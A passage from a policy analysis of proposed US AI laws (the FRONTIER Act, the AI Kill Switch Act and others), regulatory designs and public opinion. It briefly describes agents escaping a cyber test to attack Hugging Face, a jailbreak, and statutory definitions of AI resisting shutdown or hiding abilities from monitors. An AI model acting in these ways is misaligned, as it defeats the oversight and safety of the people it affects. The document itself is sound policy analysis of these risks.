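The dates leave a larger gap. Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the President signed the bill. Developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system to receive incident reports. For several months, neither California nor the federal government could require a developer to report that it had lost control of a model. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

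On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still not public. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the revision would also broaden incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

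A federal floor would protect future state laws more than existing ones, because the July bill is already stricter than the states on several points. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, its definition of an incident is broader than any of the three states', and its daily fines could quickly exceed theirs. Courts would also have to decide what counts as stricter. If a state required a brief report within 24 hours and the federal law required a full one within 72, the state rule would be stricter on timing and the federal rule on content. The revised bill should therefore specify that state and federal law are compared one duty at a time, and name an official to settle close cases before they reach court.

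In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any version not passed before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Four other proposals

The July FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft's preemption was much broader but temporary, while the FRONTIER Act's has no expiry date. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that development included everything a developer did before deployment. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), this would have covered a California law requiring developers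 to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes.

LawAI thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill narrowed preemption.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. By then they had released a summary but not the text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats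 ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

In the table below, a dash marks a point that the sponsors' summary or the bill's main testing provisions leave open.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what finding | For how long | What notice | What appeal | Role of Congress | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Commerce sets standards; a court can order compliance | A developer broke its safety duties | Preemption lasts three years | Through the court case | Through the courts | Must vote to extend preemption | Displaces laws on developing AI models; keeps general laws and rules on deployment |
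| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A "covered incident" has occurred | No limit | None required before an order | Petition to the department within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Receives a report on each order | No general preemption; overrides state public-records laws for companies' confidential submissions |
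| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | A developer has not taken part in testing | Until it takes part | — | — | Receives a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days | — |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency, applying a ban set by Congress | A system matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | The ban is permanent; a wider pause lasts until the agency has rules | — | — | Decides on the ban and the pause itself | — |

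Under all four bills, officials whom the President can dismiss would apply the law. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has little choice about this if it wants an agency to issue binding orders. The bills therefore differ mainly in how much Congress decides beforehand.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would leave more decisions to Congress than the other bills, but it would still give a new agency a great deal of discretion. It defines superintelligence to include a system that officials could "easily" modify to match people across many tasks. Depending on how strictly officials read that definition, it might cover models already on sale or nothing at all. The President could also affect the length of the pause, which would end only when the agency was running and had clear rules. A president could prolong it by leaving the agency unstaffed, or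 end it early by approving weak rules. The vague definition is more worrying because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would postpone the choice of a permanent system for governing frontier AI. The version on Congress.wiki directs the Energy Department to collect evidence from its tests and propose ways to oversee or prevent superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The advantage is that Congress would know more before it chose. But the same department would run the tests and write the plan, so Congress would need an independent way to check both.

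### June 12 under the FRONTIER Act

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days and ended before any court ruled on them. If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force, events might have gone as follows:

1. *Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak.* Nobody has to report it. A user who gets round a model's safeguards has not obviously caused a loss of control, and the bill does not mention jailbreaks. Amazon can still warn the government, as it did.
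2. *Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, assesses the danger.* He must conclude that Fable creates a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage by giving help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". Anthropic replies that at least eight models can reproduce the exploit. The bill is unclear about whether that matters, because it exempts information that people can get from a source *other than* an AI model of this kind.
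3. *Lutnick gives notice.* Anthropic gets a chance to answer and fix the problem. By the government's account, officials had asked it to do so in June and it refused. The bill sets no minimum notice, so an hour might be enough.
4. *Lutnick issues a provisional order on June 12.* Unlike the real letter, it has to describe the danger, the reasons, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would satisfy him. He can exempt trusted users of Mythos 5 from the start. He can also still restrict foreigners alone, which would again force Anthropic to shut out everyone.
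5. *Congress receives the order by June 15.* The commerce and judiciary committees get a copy and any technical assessment. In reality, four House members were still asking for the evidence on June 18.
6. *Anthropic asks for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.* If it does both on June 13, Lutnick must answer the second request by June 27 and decide after the hearing by July 13.
7. *Lutnick lifts the order in stages on June 26 and June 30.* Each time he publishes his reasons, with any secrets removed. The bill does not require him to publish a provisional order when he issues it, so the public might first see an official explanation two weeks after losing the model.

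No judge would have reviewed the order under this bill either, because Lutnick would have withdrawn it before he needed a final order. Anthropic's customers would be worse off than they were in June. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over the export controls, could not have gone to court, and the bill offers hearings only to developers.

The act would still have improved the episode, mainly by requiring Lutnick to say what was wrong and what would fix it. A small change to the act would also let a court review the order. The court could hold a private hearing within, say, a week of a provisional order and decide only whether the Secretary had a reasonable basis for it. Because the hearing would follow the order, the Secretary could still act within the hour.

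OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is harder to fit into the bill because the administration asked for it and the company agreed. The exclusivity clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model's release because of imminent catastrophic risk. A request backed by an implied threat might qualify, but OpenAI would have had to sue to find out. A duty to report such requests to the committees within three days, as with formal orders, would reveal them without a lawsuit.

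### June 12 under the Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Homeland Security could order them to do so only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- the system interferes with an order to shut it down;
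- it behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The jailbreak probably fits none of these. Fable did what a researcher asked, nobody was hurt, and the researchers appear to have been testing it. An official could call it a loss of control because Anthropic never intended the model to write exploits, but by that reasoning almost any jailbreak would be one.

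If Homeland Security had issued an order anyway at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic would have had until the same time on Sunday to ask it to reconsider. The department would then have had five days to answer, and not answering would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic could also have challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit by August 11. It would have reached a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but this bill does not specify how quickly the judges must rule, what test they should apply or when the order would expire.

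The Kill Switch Act has no exclusivity clause. Even if it had been law in June, Lutnick could have ignored it and sent the same export-control letter, with the same result.

Letting officials act only after an incident protects developers from intervention based on speculative fears, but it gives officials no power to prevent the first disaster. The bill may also fail to cover the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so the company could argue that the attack happened during structured testing and doesn't count. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The House text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so its drafters could hardly have had the case in mind. They could now add that an incident counts whenever a system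 affects computers outside the test.

### What Congress could do for itself

The Center for American Progress wants the administration to disclose its decisions on model releases, courts to be able to review them, and Congress to have a way to override them. The FRONTIER Act would provide much of the disclosure and some of the court review. It does not include a congressional override, and an ordinary one would achieve little because the president could veto it.

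As drafted, the bill would let the Secretary renew a final order every 90 days indefinitely. A limit on renewals would work better. Congress could let an order last 180 days in total and require a new statute to extend it. The President would then have to win the votes for an extension. Congress might deadlock and let a dangerous model back onto the market, so the exclusivity clause should allow a new order based on new evidence if that happens.

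Advance notice suits slower decisions. The AI OVERWATCH Act, in its original form, would have given Congress 30 days' notice before Commerce licensed exports of advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. Delaying a chip shipment by a month does little harm. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released only on November 19. With advance notice, Congress could have learned of such approvals much sooner.

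The sponsors' updated version goes further and would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. By early December, legislators were trying to add language from it to the annual defence bill. A ban would let Congress make the decision itself, without needing the votes to overturn someone else's.

#### A committee for AI

The June draft shows why some Democrats want a special committee. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills.

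As recently as October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined to rule out a House select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose that kind of panel. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him on December 1. Schumer has not taken a position.

Congress can set up either kind of committee without the President's signature. A select committee would be easier, since it needs a vote of only one house. It could investigate the June restriction and the summer's incidents while Energy and Commerce kept control of the FRONTIER Act, an arrangement that might reassure the chairmen. A joint committee could give both houses the same evidence and spare agencies from briefing each separately, but the atomic energy committee's history is a reason not to give it sole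 control of legislation.

More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. The members want it to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions and to find out why. A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, so it will depend on companies and agencies to cooperate.

#### People who can read the tests

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act gives Congress its own technical staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees could receive a technical assessment of a dangerous model within three days and have nobody able to judge it. The intelligence committees, which have the most experience with classified evidence, would not receive the assessment.

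The bill does give a small role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The office would report every year on whether the licensed verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Congress could also let the office examine the Secretary's evidence, with access to the model itself. It could not let the office cancel an order, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher* that the head of this agency cannot exercise executive power. But a judge, a committee or a developer at a hearing could use a report that the evidence was weak.

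### The objection that Congress is too slow and too divided

The record so far supports this objection. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills from the June package in July, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor.

Legislators also disagree about what to pass. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, were early critics of the June draft's preemption, while two technology trade groups supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Trahan's revision may satisfy some of these critics but lose her Republican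 co-author. That would be a bad trade, because the bill will need Republican votes. Senate Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and much further from the number needed to override a veto.

Congress has to pass a law only once. After that, the Secretary can use the emergency power within an hour when a model causes alarm. Routine updates don't need new legislation either, because the FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to review the rules on safety frameworks every year. The exception is the ban on lowering the computing threshold, which the sponsors could easily remove.

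This reply does not help if no law ever passes. But Congress can improve the odds by attaching an AI bill to one that members of both parties consider essential. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. Supporters of chip controls are already trying this approach, and both Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, have backed adding restrictions to this year's defence bill.

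Democrats could also strike a bargain with Trump. The FRONTIER Act would give his Commerce Secretary a clear power to suspend a model for Americans as well as foreigners, on much firmer legal ground than the June letter. In return, the President would have to give up improvised controls and explain his decisions. Democrats would be taking a risk, since the power could be used immediately and the safeguards have gaps. The trade would be worth making if they first won prompt court review and a limit on renewals. Without those changes, the bill would mostly legalise a repeat of the June action, with better documentation.

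## One regulator, several agencies or private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to the Commerce Department. Congress could instead leave AI to the agencies that already regulate medicines, cars and banks. It could create one regulator, as the European Union has done for general-purpose models, or let private bodies check developers under government supervision.

| Design | Who sets standards | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who punishes |
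|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agencies (United States, Britain) | Each agency for its own sector | A central institute, by agreement with developers | Each agency can stop products in its sector; none has clear power over a general-purpose model | Each agency, under its own laws |
| One regulator (European Union) | The European Commission, within limits set by legislation | Developers, and the Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the courts |
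| Competing private bodies, which developers may join | Each private body | Each private body | Nobody | The body withdraws its certificate, and the developer loses protection from some lawsuits |
| One private body, which developers must join | The private body, with a supervising agency's approval | The private body | The private body before release, the agency afterwards | The private body for lesser violations, the agency for major ones |

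### Several agencies under one President

The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, the highway safety agency investigates self-driving cars, and bank regulators examine the models that lenders rely on. These agencies know what can go wrong in a hospital or a bank, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. But a general-purpose model that helps someone attack a power grid may fall outside every agency's field.

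A system like this needs an organization to test the general-purpose models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It can test models and advise other agencies, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them easier to hijack than American ones. Its findings on Anthropic's Fable 5 would have been most useful during the dispute of June 2026, but they stayed private.

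In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accept that overlapping agencies can make duplicate or contradictory demands, but they doubt that merging agencies is usually the answer. They prefer to have agencies consult one another, sign written agreements, issue joint rules and accept some coordination by the White House, which keeps the advantage of a second opinion.

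One of their examples is car standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited greenhouse gases from cars, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards. A car that burns less petrol emits less carbon dioxide, so the two agencies regulated nearly the same thing. In 2010 they issued joint standards that let a manufacturer satisfy both with one national fleet. (Freeman had helped negotiate the deal as a White House adviser, so she was not a neutral judge of it.) Some of the burden of overlap remained, because the agencies had different rules for crediting manufacturers that exceeded the standards. In 2016 manufacturers asked the agencies to reconcile their rules.

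Having two agencies gave the public a second analysis in 2018, when the first Trump administration proposed to freeze the standards. The administration claimed, based on the highway agency's model, that the freeze would save up to 1,000 lives a year. EPA engineers corrected what they considered errors in that model and found that the freeze would slightly increase deaths. Their analysis entered the public record, where critics could use it. But both agencies answered to the same President, so the EPA could not decide separately, and they published the proposal with the highway agency's figures. In 2025, after Trump's return, the EPA proposed to repeal its limits and the highway agency proposed to weaken its standards.

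Something similar could happen with AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Ferguson is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and the President can dismiss him from the commission. This doesn't mean he will be lenient with the companies, but he would have little independence to resist if the White House wanted to protect one of them.

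Congress could still get some benefit from having separate agencies if it required each to publish its technical assessment, with secrets removed, before the White House reconciles the assessments. The EPA engineers' work became public only because somebody put it in the file.

### The European Commission's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an AI Office in 2024 to supervise developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. The strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of these models must test for large-scale dangers and reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

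The Commission can now demand documents and examine a model itself or through outside experts. It can order a developer to reduce a danger, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation will be $1 million.

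One office therefore does most of what the American proposals would divide between Commerce, licensed verifiers and auditors, but several other institutions can limit it:

- The European Parliament or the member governments can block a Commission decision to change the computing threshold, usually within three months. Congress lost this kind of veto in *Chadha*.
- National authorities supervise most particular uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, though most of those duties have yet to begin.
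- European judges can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines.
- A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the AI Office that a model is dangerous, but the office does not have to act.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is not independent of politics. The Commission funds European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, whose President has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. It could therefore be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly against an American developer in return for a trade concession. National authorities could not take over the case, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

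The office's main product so far is a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like such a breach, although California's law did not cover it. It is less clear that the duty to report applies if some of the models involved were not yet on sale in Europe.

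The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge it. Nobody knows whether it would order a leading American model off the market, or how long a court would take to review the order. The European Act also has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's immediate provisional order. The European system may work well for steady supervision but poorly in emergencies.

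### Britain's shared system

Britain has no general AI regulator. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, under the laws they already enforced. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers but has no power to keep a model off the market.

A dispute over Grok, xAI's chatbot, showed the overlap and the gaps in this arrangement. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating the social network X after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. In February the data protection regulator began investigating how X and xAI had handled personal data. The two regulators could address the same harm under different laws, but Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service because the Online Safety Act did not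 cover every kind of chatbot.

British regulators have more legal protection from ministers than American agencies now have from the President, but that protection is limited. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out the chairman of the competition authority and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would give people one place to complain and could cover harms that no existing law reaches. It would help less with medicines or banking, where existing regulators already have specialists, so it would be better to add it alongside them than to replace them. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the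 time the committee reported. Britain's regulators have therefore had no binding rules for frontier models to enforce, so their ability to enforce such rules is untested.

Americans have called for a single regulator too. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former antitrust official, argue that AI needs an expert federal agency, as railroads and atomic power did. They are mainly concerned about the power of a few companies. An agency could limit that power, but it could not limit the power of the President.

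### Ball's competing private bodies

Dean Ball, who has criticised the present system as improvised licensing, proposed a private alternative before he joined the Trump administration. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer could join any of these bodies, or none. If it joined one and met that body's standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it for negligence or a similar wrong.

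If a criminal used a certified company's model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer. Ball compares the developer to a phone company, which people cannot sue when a swindler calls them. The protection would not cover harm that a developer caused itself. Ball thinks OpenAI, for example, should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded people. His paper appeared more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

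Ball argues against a single government regulator. Lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies would lobby it to protect their jobs from AI, and it would have to settle political disputes that belong in a legislature. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress may not fund them properly. Developers would also hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that might use it against them.

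He gives the Commerce Department's export control bureau as an example of poor funding. After the Fable 5 dispute, the bureau's head told Congress that technical analysis was CAISI's job. A poorly funded regulator may keep all its power but be less able to use it well.

Competition between private bodies could encourage better methods, but it also gives them a reason to be lenient, since a body that fails too many models may lose members to one that passes them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes one of Ball's safeguards against this. The government could withdraw its approval from a whole body after one member's safety failure, and every member would lose its protection. This would give members a reason to watch one another, but Thomas objects that it works poorly in a body with very few members, where there is little pressure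 from other companies.

He also points out that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed what the developer could pay. If so, protection from such lawsuits is also a weak incentive to join Ball's system. A company would join mainly to avoid claims for ordinary fraud and hacking, which it could afford to pay, and might give less thought to the disasters that matter most.

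### California's voluntary auditors

California adopted part of this idea on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, as the bill's source. An earlier version would have created a state AI standards commission, and Thomas wrote in April that it could give companies some protection from liability. The final law includes neither the commission nor the liability protection.

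The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must also decide what justifies suspending or removing one, such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Engineers from competing AI companies will join safety experts in the working groups that advise on standards.

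No company has to hire one of these auditors. If somebody sues a developer, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is sensible, because a jury can consider the audit without having to clear the developer on the strength of it. It also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit than Ball's plan would. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and gives January 1 as its effective date, but the criteria may not exist for another year after that.

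Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or have interests that would impair their judgement. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The state's frontier law, SB 53, does not require an audit, so AB 1405 will matter most for other laws unless the legislature adds an audit requirement, as Illinois has done.

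Legislators also weakened a rule on conflicts of interest. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have stopped an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only stops individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the day after signing a favourable report. The state had estimated that a 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, and a longer ban on changing jobs would have added little to that.

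The White House accord's deadline for hiring outside auditors falls a year before California's criteria are due. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord does not name the auditors or say what they must test. The accord lets developers choose auditors that have no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility, and says the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promises. Proving that a company broke its promise by choosing a weak auditor would be much harder than proving that it hired none.

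### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private non-profit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. These firms must join FINRA to trade securities, and their fees pay for its budget of about $1.3 billion. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

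Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a similar body for AI on April 29, 2026. Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, popularized the idea in an essay on July 14. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) pointed out the resemblance to Thomas's plan, but this does not prove that Hassabis took the idea from him. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to run the body and industry to fund it. It would work with government laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

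Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a new body modeled on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have supervised the body. The accord that Trump signed in September does not create such a body or name an agency to supervise the companies.

An AI body of this kind would not have to answer to the SEC, which has expertise in brokers but knows very little about pathogens. Fortune (2026) suggested that only the SEC has explicit authority to supervise such bodies, but Congress has given other agencies similar roles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, supervises a private body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid.

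Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would build the supervising agency from part of CAISI, separated from NIST but still in the Commerce Department. He sets out how the private body would work:

1. Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations joins. The agency, not the members, can change the threshold.
2. Independent members outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. They serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.
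3. The body's staff write rules, which need the agency's approval. If the body does not produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency can write its own.
4. Models must pass safety tests before release, including models that a company uses only internally. A company can contest a finding before the board, the agency and finally a federal court.
5. The agency handles the most serious cases, such as suspending a model already on sale.

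He would let the body pay engineers about $1 million a year, which no civil service does. The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold it.

Compulsory membership is the plan's best feature. Today, a developer that spends longer on safety tests risks losing customers to one that does not, and competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A body created by Congress could set the same minimum for all of them. The plan's weakness is that this body might have only about a dozen members, each rich enough to fight every decision, whereas FINRA can discipline one broker out of thousands with little difficulty. Thomas replies that the public and the agency could watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands.

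The private body might also lose its independence over time. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the federal government gradually took more control of securities self-regulation, as the SEC went from keeping its power in reserve to being directly involved. The same could happen in AI, especially after a disaster. Power would then pass from the private board to the supervising agency, and so to the President.

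### The constitutional objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, argues that a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without any such appointment, and concludes that "the presidency can't be privatized". The argument, which the foundation also made in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, is an advocate's position rather than a court ruling.

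The usual reply is that FINRA's staff are private employees and that properly appointed SEC commissioners make the final decisions. Thomas relies on similar supervision to answer the related objection that Congress may not give government power to a private group. Courts take that objection seriously, and in 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that could block a release would need to offer equally prompt review.

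The reply is less convincing for a new body designed by Congress. In 2010 the Supreme Court considered the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress had created to inspect auditors after Enron collapsed. The Court contrasted the board with private self-regulatory bodies because the government had created it and appointed its members, and it treated those members as federal officers. An AI body whose first directors were named in a statute, one of the options Thomas suggests, would be rather like that board.

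The same case offers a safer model. The Court accepted that the SEC could appoint the board's members, but only if it could also dismiss them freely. Congress could let the head of the supervising agency appoint and dismiss the directors of an AI body. That would answer most of Morgan's objection, but the body would not have the independence from the President that Thomas wants. Congress may be able to give a private board either binding powers or that independence, but giving it both would risk a long lawsuit.

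### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial regulation also shows the risk of letting companies pay the people who check them. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen a strong reason not to upset its client. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Public oversight can be compromised too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using secret lists of upcoming inspections, obtained through people it had hired from the board that inspects it. An AI developer would benefit just as much from a list of the dangerous abilities an auditor planned to test.

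SB 813 lets an auditor accept a market fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The company therefore cannot make payment conditional on a favorable result, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

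An AI auditor's work is harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, which anyone with the right instrument can repeat. Nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model would help to make a pathogen. But the other parts of the experiment would be easy to copy. A state or federal agency could collect the fees, assign an auditor to each developer and change the auditor every few years. California's new laws and the White House accord instead let developers choose their own auditors.

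## What surveys and experiments show about public support

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more. Pollsters have asked less often who should regulate it, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Public support matters because a later president or Congress can more easily scrap a rule that voters dislike, and because people accept a decision more readily if they think the right person made it. But it is poor evidence about which arrangement would prevent an attack, since hardly any voters have seen a model's test results.

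### Support for rules

In a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

Demand for regulation stayed high after the White House began to intervene. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the centre surveyed mostly the same people again between June 16 and July 19, 68% thought so, including 58% of Republicans. By then the Commerce Department had issued its order on Fable 5. The three-point rise is too small to count as a change,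 and many respondents may not have heard about the order, but there is no sign that the order satisfied people who wanted more regulation.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter rules, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, about a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported a "formal review process" for AI models before their wide release. Some supporters may have had Trump's voluntary tests in mind, and others compulsory tests or a law like the FRONTIER Act.

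Voters also seem less worried about China than the White House is. About eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half think the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). When Fox News (2025) asked registered voters to choose, 80% preferred careful development and 19% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. Most people would presumably like both, but these answers suggest that competing with China is not a popular reason for giving a president more power over AI.

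### Who should regulate

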